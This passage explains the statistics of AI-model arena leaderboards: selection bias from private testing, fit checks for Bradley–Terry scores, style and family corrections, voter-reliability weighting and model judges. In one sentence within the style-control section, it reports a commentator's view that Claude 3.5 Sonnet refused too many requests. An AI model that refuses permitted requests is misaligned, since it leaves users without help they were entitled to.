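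### Whether fresh votes remove the gain

Arena also argued that the gain quickly disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. New votes are free of the selection effect, since nobody used them to choose the variant. But if the site keeps the test votes and combines them with the new ones, the remaining overestimate is

original overestimate × test votes / (test votes + new votes).

Suppose each of ten equal variants received 2,000 test votes.

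| New votes after release | Overestimate if test votes still count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 points | ±15 |
| 2,000 | 6 points | ±11 |
| 8,000 | 2.4 points | ±7 |
| 18,000 | 1.2 points | ±5 |

The gain fades, but it is largest on release day, when the score is likely to attract the most attention. At the time, Arena's practice was to announce a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In its reply, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until the model had another 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In the example, half the overestimate would remain when Arena removed the label.

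Using only votes cast after release would remove the overestimate immediately, but the interval would be wider at first, at ±15 points instead of ±11 after 2,000 new votes. For a popular model, the difference would soon be negligible.

Real variants are rarely equal, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Arena makes this point when it says that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Developers can estimate how much of the lead to believe from the spread of their own test scores:

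genuine share = 1 − (standard error)² / (variance of the observed scores).

If ten variants have confidence intervals of ±18 points and their scores have a standard deviation of 13, about half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between the variants. The best variant will typically score about 20 points above the average, and about 10 of those points should remain if new votes are collected. These estimates are rough because they rest on only ten scores.

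New votes don't remove biases that the arena's visitors share. If visitors favour long answers, the variant that wins the private test will tend to write longer ones, and it will keep winning after release for the same reason.

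## Testing whether one score per model fits the votes

The ratings and intervals so far assume that one score per model is enough to predict every matchup. This assumption is strong because any two results then determine a third. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 70% against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1. Multiplying them gives 3.5 to 1, so A has to beat C 77.8% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

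In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition. Let ℓ_AB be the log-odds that A beats B, so that ℓ_BA is the same number with the opposite sign. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that one score per model can reproduce all the win rates exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of models:

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0.

With real votes, the sum is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst has to allow for chance. In the earlier example with 100 votes per pair, A beat B 55–45, B beat C 60–40 and A beat C 70–30. The sum is −0.24 with a standard error of 0.36, which is compatible with one score per model. With ten times as many votes and the same percentages, the sum would be 2.1 standard errors from zero, and one score per model would look doubtful.

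### Models from the same family

Bakshi and colleagues tested the assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair of models, they compared the direct result with the one implied by both models' results against shared opponents. If a large model wins 55% of its votes against a third model and a small one wins 45%, the large model should win about 60% of the votes between the two. The researchers averaged these estimates over at least three shared opponents. The direct and implied results come from different votes, so a chance error in one doesn't affect the other.

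If one score per model were enough, a line fitted to the direct log-odds plotted against the log-odds implied by shared opponents would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models but higher for models from the same family. For example, Llama 3 70B had a 64.7% win rate against Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. Those win rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 rating points.

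The researchers then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula for each kind of relation:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B).

For unrelated models, k is 1. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

| Relation | Pairs | Slope in the direct check | k, ties dropped (95% interval) | k, ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.28 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.19 |
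| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.23 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.10 |
| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.10 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.06 |

The last column is the most relevant to Arena's published scores, because Arena has counted ties as half-wins. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and counting those ties as half-wins moves their results closer to even.

The timing of the votes doesn't seem to explain the effect, even though new models are often compared with their predecessors soon after launch. The multipliers hardly changed when the researchers gave every model a separate score for each week, and k was 0.99 for unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which are imprecise on their own but also above 1.

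People judge similar models more decisively, even though similar answers should be harder to tell apart. The proposed explanation is that related models share the features that divide voters. Suppose two versions of a model both explain why the sky is blue in bullet points. A reader who dislikes bullet points will hold them against both answers, so the choice depends on their other differences. If one version is better in those respects, it will win consistently. When one of these versions is compared with an unrelated model that writes plain sentences, the reader's taste in layout also affects the vote and makes the outcome less predictable.

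In statistical terms, the random parts of a voter's opinion of the two answers have a correlation, ρ. If ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated models, then

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

If unrelated models have no correlation, a k of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 between versions of the same model. Ratings in PRISM, where people scored several answers on one screen, offer some support. After adjusting for each model's average, scores had a correlation of 0.50 between two versions of a model and 0.14 between unrelated models, though the data included only two pairs of versions. Versions could also be similar because they tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Arena's votes can't fully separate this from shared features that voters like or dislike.

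The correction barely changes the ranking, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Models moved 2.2 points on average, and no two related models swapped places. The largest move was 8 points, about the gap between first and second place in Arena's November 2026 text ranking.

The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues simulated three ways of estimating how often the new version wins. The table shows each method's typical error in percentage points.

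| Decisive votes on the new version | Against other models, plain scores | Against other models, corrected with k | Against the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With plain scores, the error never falls below about 2.5 points, however many votes the developer collects. The corrected column understates the error because the simulation assumes that the developer knows k exactly. When the researchers applied family multipliers from older votes to newer models, the predictions became too lopsided. Direct votes avoid this problem and were the most accurate at every sample size.

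### More scatter than chance allows

An analyst can also check the fit by measuring how far each pair's results fall from the predictions. For a pair with n votes and a predicted win rate p, the squared difference between actual and expected wins should average n × p(1 − p). The analyst divides each squared difference by that amount, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of pairs minus the number of fitted parameters. The resulting ratio should be close to 1 if the formula is right and the votes are independent. A higher ratio is called overdispersion.

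Bakshi and colleagues found a ratio of 1.71 in the votes up to August 2024. The usual remedy is to multiply every standard error by the square root of the ratio, here 1.31, which widens an interval of ±10 points to ±13. The basic sandwich formula and a bootstrap that draws single votes don't make this adjustment, because both treat each vote as a separate unit and the excess variation appears only in the totals for each pair of models.

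In the votes from 2025 the ratio was only 1.13, but this doesn't mean that the formula had become more accurate. The older data had about 430 decisive votes per pair and the newer data about 90. Chance error shrinks as votes accumulate, while an error in the formula stays the same size and so becomes easier to see. If τ is the typical error in a pair's predicted log-odds, the ratio is roughly

1 + n × p(1 − p) × τ².

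If p(1 − p) is 0.22, τ is 0.08 to 0.09 in both datasets, which is about 15 rating points, or 2 percentage points in win probability near an even split. Repeat voters could also produce overdispersion, but their effect wouldn't necessarily grow with the number of votes per pair.

An error of this size limits how much additional votes on the same pair can improve the estimate. After roughly 600 votes, the error in the formula is as large as the chance error. Someone estimating a model's overall score should then collect further votes against new opponents.

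### Style as an extra term

The multiplier for related models changes how much a gap in scores counts. Style control works differently, by adding something to one side. It keeps one score per model but estimates how much voters reward length and formatting, using the same kind of extra terms (βx) that Arena's fit includes for the left-hand advantage. The four x values compare the two answers' length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, x starts as

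(length of left − length of right) / (length of left + length of right),

which the analyst then standardises. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long (0.33) than when they are 500 and 520 (0.02).

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024, after GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, had ranked surprisingly high. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared the model's answers with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o-mini's many lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests.

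With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Arena reported that length had by far the largest effect. The four terms don't cover refusals, so any votes that Claude lost by refusing still counted against its score.

A style-controlled score predicts which model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting. Suppose β for length is 0.6 before standardising, and model A's answers are typically twice as long as B's. The length term adds 0.2 to A's log-odds of winning, or 35 rating points. If A leads B by 30 points in the ordinary ranking, it will be about 5 points behind after the adjustment.

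Whether that is fairer to B depends on why voters preferred the longer answers. The estimate of β comes largely from comparing battles between the same two models, to see whether A wins more often when its answer is unusually long. But A may also have explained more in those answers. Arena gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The adjustment would then take away points that A had earned. The votes alone can't show how often this happens, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. A collector could test the effect of formatting by showing voters the same content with and without headings and lists. Length is harder to test fairly because shortening an answer usually removes content too.

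Adding more terms doesn't solve the problem. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that also adjusts for emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena concedes that a positive tone may go with better answers. Each new term requires a judgment about what the ranking should reward, so it makes sense to publish the adjusted ranking beside the ordinary one.

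### Separate rankings by language and task

Models may also be good at different things. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* argues that a single ranking hides groups of voters with conflicting preferences, and that these groups differ mainly by language. It uses 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. It fits a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to every language, language family and task with at least 50 votes, and to combinations of them.

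The paper's evidence against the single ranking is weaker than it looks. It reports that 72% of decisive votes (the abstract says nearly two-thirds) are canceled by an opposite vote on the same two models. But if one model wins 64% of the votes against another, the 36% it loses cancel an equal number of its wins, so 72% of the votes cancel out. Voters who want the same things could still split this way, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer.

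The paper also calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable, because the first would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time. It calculates that figure from a 50-point gap between them on Arena's website, using a formula in which 400 points mean odds of e to one. On Arena's scale, 400 points mean odds of ten to one, so the correct win rate is 57%. In the paper's own ranking of 52 models, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, which implies a win rate of 82%.

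The group rankings appear to fit much better than the single one, but the paper tests each ranking on the votes used to fit it. With only 50 votes on 52 models, such a test shows almost nothing. Linking all the models takes at least 51 votes, and scores can fit any set of votes perfectly if the matchups form no loops. The paper also treats the wide spread of scores within languages, two orders of magnitude above the global spread, as a sign of agreement. The global spread is 277 points, and a spread a hundred times as wide would mean odds of about 10⁶⁹ to one between the best and worst models. No group of voters is that consistent. More likely, some models won or lost all their few votes, which sends their scores towards infinity. Random groups of votes had smaller spreads, but that comparison is fair only if the random groups had as few votes as the language groups.

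In the paper, five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them gave the winner a high enough probability. High coverage is easy to reach with five rankings because the best one is chosen for each vote after the result is known. Five rankings that confidently picked winners at random would cover about 97% of the votes (1 − 0.5⁵).

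Languages and tasks may still matter. The paper reports that Grok 4, third overall, came last among votes in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. This could be a real weakness or the result of too few votes. The evidence is better for topics. Bakshi and colleagues divided prompts into 20 topics and measured where each model did better or worse than its overall score predicted. Even with the votes between them excluded, related models had more similar strengths and weaknesses than unrelated ones, which chance alone would not produce.

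### Cycles and richer models

In a cycle, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Differences in taste can produce a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

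One score per model can also fail to fit the votes when there is no cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, there is no cycle as long as A beats C at least half the time. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) gives a formal test for it. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, the higher of the two rates. Bradley–Terry requires a single value, about 77.8%. If A beat C 72% of the time, the votes would contradict Bradley–Terry, but the models would still rank A, B, C.

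Xing tested the Bradley–Terry condition on 15,001 decisive Arena votes, using 32 models and the 74 pairs with at least 100 such votes. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. To see how much chance alone would leave unexplained, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The average was 2.5%, and 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2% or more.

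One score per model therefore probably doesn't fit these votes exactly, but the error is small. After a rough correction for chance, Xing estimates that the best scores lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote. This corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in a typical predicted win rate, which matches the estimate from the overdispersion. No single loop of three models stood out, so the result isn't evidence of a cycle among any particular models. The evidence against one score per model was weaker when Xing counted ties as half-wins (p = 0.06).

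A single score per model may fit the votes of model judges less well than those of people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested, even after extra controls. One of the datasets consists of moral dilemmas, so the violations may be smaller when models compare answers to ordinary prompts.

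Models that give each competitor several numbers instead of one can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one that predicted almost every choice correctly on datasets of cyclic preferences, where Bradley–Terry did much worse. But that only shows that the method can learn cycles when there are many of them. Whether it helps on an arena depends on how common cycles are there.

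Bakshi and colleagues tested several richer models on held-out Arena votes, including a cyclic model and Ameli and colleagues' model, which allows correlations between competitors. Each of these two adds four parameters per competitor, or 516 for the 129 AI models in the older data. Both predicted new votes almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry, and did worse on pairs absent from the fitting data. Bakshi and colleagues report that Ameli and colleagues' own held-out tests gave mixed results, depending on the measure.

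The family correction, with only six extra parameters, did better on every test, but the gain was small. It reduced the prediction error by about 1 millinat per vote (a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information). For comparison, plain Bradley–Terry has an error of about 1,050 millinats, and a prediction based only on how common ties are has an error of about 1,097. Nearly all of the correction's improvement came from predicting ties better.

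A small correction can beat a flexible one because it uses each AI model's company and version, which are known before anyone votes. Xing shows that votes alone can't separate a small difference in quality from a large one that voters find hard to see. A flexible correction has to infer which pairs are unusual from their results, and with a few hundred votes per pair it partly fits chance variation.

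### When to add terms or split the ranking

Plain Bradley–Terry is good enough for ordering a broad set of mostly unrelated models. An analyst can confirm this by holding out a fifth of the votes and checking that the predicted win rates match the actual ones, both overall and within the groups that matter. If the ranking will be used to predict individual matchups, it should carry a warning that the predictions can be wrong by a couple of points even with unlimited votes. For a close decision between two models, the collector should compare them directly.

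An extra term is worth adding if the analyst can measure it without looking at the votes and it improves predictions on held-out votes. A term for the side of the screen where a response appeared is easy to justify, since nobody wants position to affect the ranking. But even a large improvement in predictions isn't enough reason to adjust for response length, because the adjustment may remove part of what users value.

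Publishing a separate ranking for a language or task takes many more than 50 votes. A model with v decisive votes against well-measured opponents has a standard error of about 347/√v points. If votes are spread evenly across 52 models, a standard error of 10 points requires about 1,200 votes per model, or 31,000 in total, since each vote involves two models. The standard error would be about 25 points with 5,000 total votes and about 250 points with 50.

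For groups of intermediate size, the analyst can give each model its global score plus an adjustment for the group, shrunk towards zero to allow for noise. If real differences between the group and everyone else are typically 20 points and the standard error of a measured difference is 25, the analyst should keep 20² / (20² + 25²), or 0.39, of that difference. A model that scores 30 points higher in Portuguese than overall would then get about 12 extra points in the Portuguese ranking. The separate ranking is worth publishing if these adjusted scores predict new Portuguese votes better than the global scores do.

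## Correcting for unreliable voters and adding model judges

The fits described so far give a random click as much weight as a vote from someone who read both answers. Analysts have tried to improve on this by estimating each voter's reliability and by adding a model judge's votes to the human votes.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

An analyst can estimate each annotator's error rate without knowing the correct labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for several clinicians assessing the same patients. With votes, the analyst starts from the majority choice on each item and counts how often each annotator disagrees with it. The analyst then re-estimates the likely answers, giving more weight to annotators who rarely disagreed, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

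Two annotators are too few, because many pairs of flip rates fit one agreement rate. Three are enough if they judge the same items and err independently:

(1 − 2ε₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Here a₁₂ is the agreement rate between annotators 1 and 2. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their flip rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. The best weight for each annotator's vote is then ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is their flip rate, which gives 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. When annotator 1 disagrees with the other two, the weighted vote is nearly tied, although a simple majority would go against annotator 1.

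Shared errors can make less accurate annotators look more reliable in these estimates. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 both err 30% of the time and always on the same items, perhaps because they pick the longer answer. They then always agree with each other, and each agrees with annotator 1 on 66% of items. The formula gives annotators 2 and 3 a flip rate of zero and raises annotator 1's from 10% to 34%. The same could happen on a panel of model judges with a common bias. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates a separate reliability for each judge on such a panel.

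Most arena items have only one vote, so there is no majority to start from. Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension of Bradley–Terry, compares each vote with the scores instead. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, then

P(voter k picks A) = (1 − ε_k) × p + ε_k × (1 − p).

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that Crowd-BT needs some items with known answers to set its starting values.

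Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter a slope, θ, which multiplies the difference in scores:

P(voter k picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k(s_A − s_B))).

A slope θ of 1 gives ordinary Bradley–Terry, a slope of 0 means the voter clicks at random, and a negative slope means the voter tends to pick the weaker model. Each vote shifts the scores in proportion to θ(y − p), whereas an Elo step uses y − p.

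Crowd-BT suits voters who sometimes misclick, while a per-voter slope suits voters who miss small differences but notice large ones. At a gap of 100 rating points, a voter without errors picks the better model 64% of the time, a voter with a 10% flip rate 61%, and a voter with a slope of 0.5 57%. At 800 points, these rates are 99%, 89% and 91%.

Suppose three people each compare models A and B on 100 prompts.

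| Voter | Votes for A | Log-odds | Slope if A is better | Slope if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 1.39 | 1 | −1 |
| Random | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed (misread the buttons) | 20 | −1.39 | −1 | 1 |

The 300 votes split evenly, so a plain fit rates the models equal. With slopes, the votes fit a 241-point lead for either model equally well, because they don't show which voter misread the buttons. If the analyst assumes that most people vote responsibly, adding a second careful voter is enough to show that A leads. A then has 230 of the 400 votes, which gives it a 53-point lead in the plain fit. The fit with slopes ignores the random voter and flips the reversed voter's choices, so A has 240 of the remaining 300 votes and a 241-point lead.

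Liu and colleagues build in that assumption by requiring the slopes to add up to one. When they left this rule out, five fits from different random starts produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times. However, the rule makes the scale depend on the number of voters. The slopes of the four voters above add up to one, but in a panel of eight with the same mix they would have to be half as large, and A's lead would double to 482 points. An analyst who wants to report gaps in points should instead fix the typical voter's slope at 1.

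### Tests with spoiled votes and spammers

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. They kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes from 42 of about 13,000 internet addresses. Adding slopes improved predictions slightly, raising the AUC from 0.750 to 0.758, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.007 on each figure. The AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher win probability to a battle that was won than to one that was lost.

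The gains were larger when the researchers spoiled all the votes of some annotators, up to half of the group. They reversed wins and losses, turned every vote into a tie, applied a treatment they called random, or mixed the three. The baselines were ordinary Bradley–Terry, which is a single fit without slopes, and Elo ratings averaged over 1,000 shuffles. The researchers compared each method's ranking from the spoiled votes with its own ranking from the clean ones. Turning votes into ties hardly affected any method. Under the other treatments, the fit with slopes was only about 30% as inconsistent as the baselines.

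The researchers also used the slopes to identify the spoiled annotators. Flagging everyone with a slope below zero gave an F1 score of 90%. This score combines the share of spoiled annotators caught with the share of flags that were correct. Raising the cut-off to 0.005, about a fifth of the average slope, gave a score of 95%.

However, the "random" treatment changed every win, half into ties and half into losses, which reverses a voter's preferences at half strength rather than simulating random clicking. The resulting slopes should therefore be negative. Someone who clicks at random has a true slope of zero, and their estimated slope will be above zero about half the time, so a cut-off at zero would miss about half of these people. The tests are good evidence that slopes can identify people who consistently vote against everyone else, but weak evidence that they can identify careless voters,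 who are probably more common.

Shejole and colleagues use the same formula with slopes between −1 and 1, and a faster way to fit it. In each round, their algorithm gives every vote a weight κ (unrelated to the agreement statistic), which is 0.25 between equals and smaller when the predicted result is lopsided. It then updates each voter's slope to

θ = Σ d / (2 Σ κd²),

where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. For the careful voter above, the top is 60 × 1.39 = 83 and the bottom is 2 × 100 × 0.216 × 1.92 = 83, so the slope stays at 1. The round ends with a set of linear equations for the scores.

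The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, each round ends close to the best solution for that round. The likelihood also rises from round to round until it levels off, possibly short of the best overall fit. The proof requires the number of comparisons to grow with the number of workers times the number of items, which is a demanding condition. The larger of their two real datasets has 250,249 comparisons, but its 4,091 workers and 9,150 items make 37 million combinations.

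Both real datasets have known answers. In one, workers judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, which of two passages was harder to read.

| Share of pairs in the correct order | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.2% | 69.6% |

The gain on faces was tiny, probably because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers, who clicked at random, always chose one side or gave reversed answers. Even when spammers made up 44% of the workforce, the methods with slopes held up best, while plain Bradley–Terry became much worse. An older algorithm with the same slope formula performed almost identically to the new one, so the improvement comes mainly from the formula.

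When nobody in their simulations gave reversed answers, plain methods did comparatively better. The methods with slopes then lost some accuracy if votes were sparse, because they had to estimate an extra number for every worker.

### How many votes it takes to assess a voter

For someone who clicks more or less at random, the standard error of the slope is about

2 / (g√n),

where n is the number of votes and g is the typical gap between the models they compared, in log-odds. To separate a random clicker (slope 0) from an ordinary voter (slope 1) with few mistakes, the standard error has to be about 0.25. That takes about 50 votes if the models are typically 200 rating points apart, 200 votes at 100 points, and 1,700 at 34 points, the distance between first and fifteenth place in Arena's November 2026 text ranking.

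Arena's users had cast an average of 2.7 votes each by January 2024, far below those numbers. Some Arena data, such as the votes in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, doesn't identify the voter.

A common compromise is to pull each voter's slope towards the average, more strongly for people with fewer votes. If true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate for someone with ten votes on models 100 points apart would keep only 7% of the measured difference from the average. This prevents extreme estimates for occasional voters, but the method then hardly changes their weight.

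### When a different taste looks like an error

The face and passage tasks have right answers, so a worker who often disagrees with the consensus is probably wrong. Disagreement is much weaker evidence of error when people are voting on preferences.

Suppose 70 out of 100 voters like long answers and pick model A over model B 90% of the time, while the other 30 like short answers and pick B 90% of the time. A wins 66% of the votes, which is a lead of 115 points. A fit that estimates a slope for each voter gives the 30 a negative slope and counts their votes for B as evidence for A. If the majority's slope is 1, A's lead becomes 382 points, which implies that A wins 90% of votes. Removing everyone with a negative slope gives the same result.

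Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their slope mainly captures how well a person tells models apart and how consistent they are with other annotators. They still suggest that a site could pay people by their slopes and warn or exclude those with low ones. Paying by slope seems unwise for preference data, because it would reward people for guessing what the majority will choose.

Catch items, which have an obvious winner, can help explain a low slope. Careless voters will get about half of them wrong, and people who misread the buttons nearly all. The 30 who like short answers should pass, provided the catch items don't depend on length.

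The analyst can also estimate slopes separately for different kinds of item. People who like short answers should have ordinary slopes when the two answers are equally long, whereas careless voters should have low slopes on everything. If many voters have low slopes, the analyst can fit a ranking to half of them and use it to predict the votes of the rest. The predictions will be no better than chance if these voters are all clicking at random. If the predictions are better than chance and the voters also pass the catch items, they probably share a taste that deserves its own ranking.

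### Simple filters

Catch items can detect carelessness with fewer votes than slopes. Ten are enough to screen out about 95% of random clickers, while slopes would need about 200 ordinary votes per person on models 100 points apart. Catch items also avoid treating the majority's taste as the standard. They are easy to include in paid work but awkward on an arena, where visitors write their own prompts and would notice if one answer belonged to a different question.

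A minimum vote count removes people whose reliability is hard to measure, though most of them may be careful voters. The 50-vote minimum that Liu and colleagues used discarded 87% of the votes and left a ranking based on the preferences of 42 heavy users.

That is a lot to require for what a reliability filter can achieve. If 10% of votes are random clicks, removing all of them without error improves precision as much as collecting 11% more votes would. For most arenas, it makes more sense to give occasional voters ordinary weight and reserve slopes for people with hundreds of votes. Even then, a low slope is better used as a reason to investigate a voter than as an automatic weight. Slopes are easier to justify when the collector suspects a large group of spammers or people voting to manipulate the ranking, since a plain fit handles those badly.

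### Adding a judge without replacing the voters

Filtering can't do much for a ranking that has too few votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues report that the top model in Arena's maths ranking in October 2026 had a rank spread of 1 to 29 (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). A model judge can vote on thousands more items at little cost, but its preferences may differ from people's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, uses human votes to correct the judge's average error.

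For the win rate of one model against another, the estimate is

h + λ × (J − j).

Here h is the model's win rate among human votes, j is its win rate according to the judge on the same items, and J is its win rate according to the judge on a much larger set of items without human votes. The weight λ controls how much the judge contributes. If both sets are random samples of the same prompts, J and j are equal on average even if the judge is biased, so the bias cancels out in J − j. This difference corrects for human voters happening to see prompts that suited one model.

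Suppose people judge 500 items and prefer A on 54% of them. A model judge prefers A on 60% of those items and on 62% of 10,000 others, and it matches the human vote on 70% of the 500.

| Method | Estimate of A's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes only (λ = 0) | 54.0% | 2.2 points |
| Best weight (λ = 0.38) | 54.8% | 2.1 points |
| Full weight (λ = 1) | 56.0% | 2.5 points |
| Judge only | 62.0% | 0.5 points |

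The judge alone gives the most precise answer and probably the least accurate, since it favoured A by 6 points more than people did on the items both judged. Full weight removes the bias but is less precise than ignoring the judge. With evenly matched models, full weight helps only if the judge matches more than 75% of human votes. The best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [Var(judge) × (1 + n/N)],

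where n is the number of items with human votes and N the number without. With that weight, the 500 human votes are worth about 590. The 10,000 judge votes have therefore done the work of about 90 human ones.

Better judges help more, but disagreement between people limits the gain. Even a judge that gave the exact split of opinion on every item couldn't predict which side the next voter would take. For evenly matched models, such a judge can multiply the effective number of human votes by at most 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the chance-corrected agreement between voters. At 73% raw agreement, κ is 0.46 and the limit is 1.85, so 500 human votes could be worth at most 925.

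Sargent and colleagues extend the method to Bradley–Terry scores and to sites that choose which models to compare partly based on earlier votes. They weight each human vote by one over the probability that the site would pick that pair. They tested the extended method on ten models, with 10,000 battles decided by simulated human votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge assessed. Adding the judge reduced the squared error of the scores by 35.6% and made the confidence intervals 19% narrower, about the same effect as adding 55% more human votes. The chance of recovering the exact order of all ten models rose from 29% to 36%.

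The gain with human voters would probably be smaller, because the test replaced them with a reward model that always gave the same verdict on the same item. If voters agreed only 73% of the time, adding the same judge would help as much as collecting roughly 20% more votes, instead of 55%.

The test also showed that the intervals are unreliable without the corrections. The researchers simulated a site that, like Arena, shows its leading models more often, and checked how often each method's 90% intervals contained the true gap between two models. For the pair with the worst coverage, the intervals contained the true gap 88% of the time with their method, 17% with a standard version of prediction-powered inference that ignores how the site picks pairs, and 0% with the judge alone.

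Sargent and colleagues prove that as long as human votes are noisy, a site can't phase them out on any pair of models without losing precision. It may be able to collect fewer votes on expensive pairs. In another simulation, the method cut the cost of running the models by 53% when the judge's predictions matched the true probability of each vote, but by 14% when they had a correlation of 0.71 with it.

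The choice of human voters still matters, because the judge is corrected towards their preferences. Model judges tend to agree more with crowd workers than with experts, so anyone who wants a ranking that reflects expert preferences needs expert votes for the correction.

### Rating a new model before people vote

A newly released model has no human votes to correct the judge with. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use older models to learn how each judge differs from people:

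log-odds that the judge prefers A = c × (s_A − s_B) + bias.

The scores s come from human votes on the older models. The slope c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about, and the bias depends on measurable features of the two answers. After estimating c and the bias, the researchers use the judge's votes on the new model to find that model's score on the human scale.

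They tested the method on 20 models with 23,284 human votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each model in turn as new. The typical error was 0.182 in log-odds, or about 32 rating points, compared with 50 points when they pooled human and judge votes without a correction. On average, the method placed a model 0.55 positions from its place in the human ranking. Its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, though error in the human scores may explain part of that shortfall.

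More judge votes can't remove all of this uncertainty, because the judges' expected votes would stay the same if every gap between human scores doubled and every judge's slope halved. So only human votes can establish how many points separate two models. Judge votes are most useful for checking whether a new model's score equals an old one's, because equal scores stay equal when the scale changes.

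Arena began publishing its own predictions, called AutoEval, on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). AutoEval's judge is a reward model trained on millions of the site's past votes. Arena reports that this model predicts human choices on text 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5.

To rate a new model, Arena takes live battles and replaces one of the two answers in each with the new model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one. Arena then runs its usual ranking calculation on these predicted votes and the human votes for other models. This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

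Arena tested the system by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicting the scores of models released later. The predicted scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes, and most were well inside the latter's confidence intervals.

A method can reach a correlation of 0.98 and still make large mistakes among the top models. If it ranked 40 models correctly except for reversing the top eight, Spearman's rank correlation would still be 0.984. Falling inside the intervals can also be an easy test, because the intervals can be wide. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, and a score from 1,000 decisive votes has an interval of about ±22 points.

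Arena's figures on pairs of models are more informative. In a test with more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their human scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15 points. Its mistakes on pairs more than 10 points apart were therefore all on those with gaps of 10 to 15 points, where its accuracy may be well below 90%. Arena gives no accuracy figure for closer pairs, and it treats models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable even with human votes.

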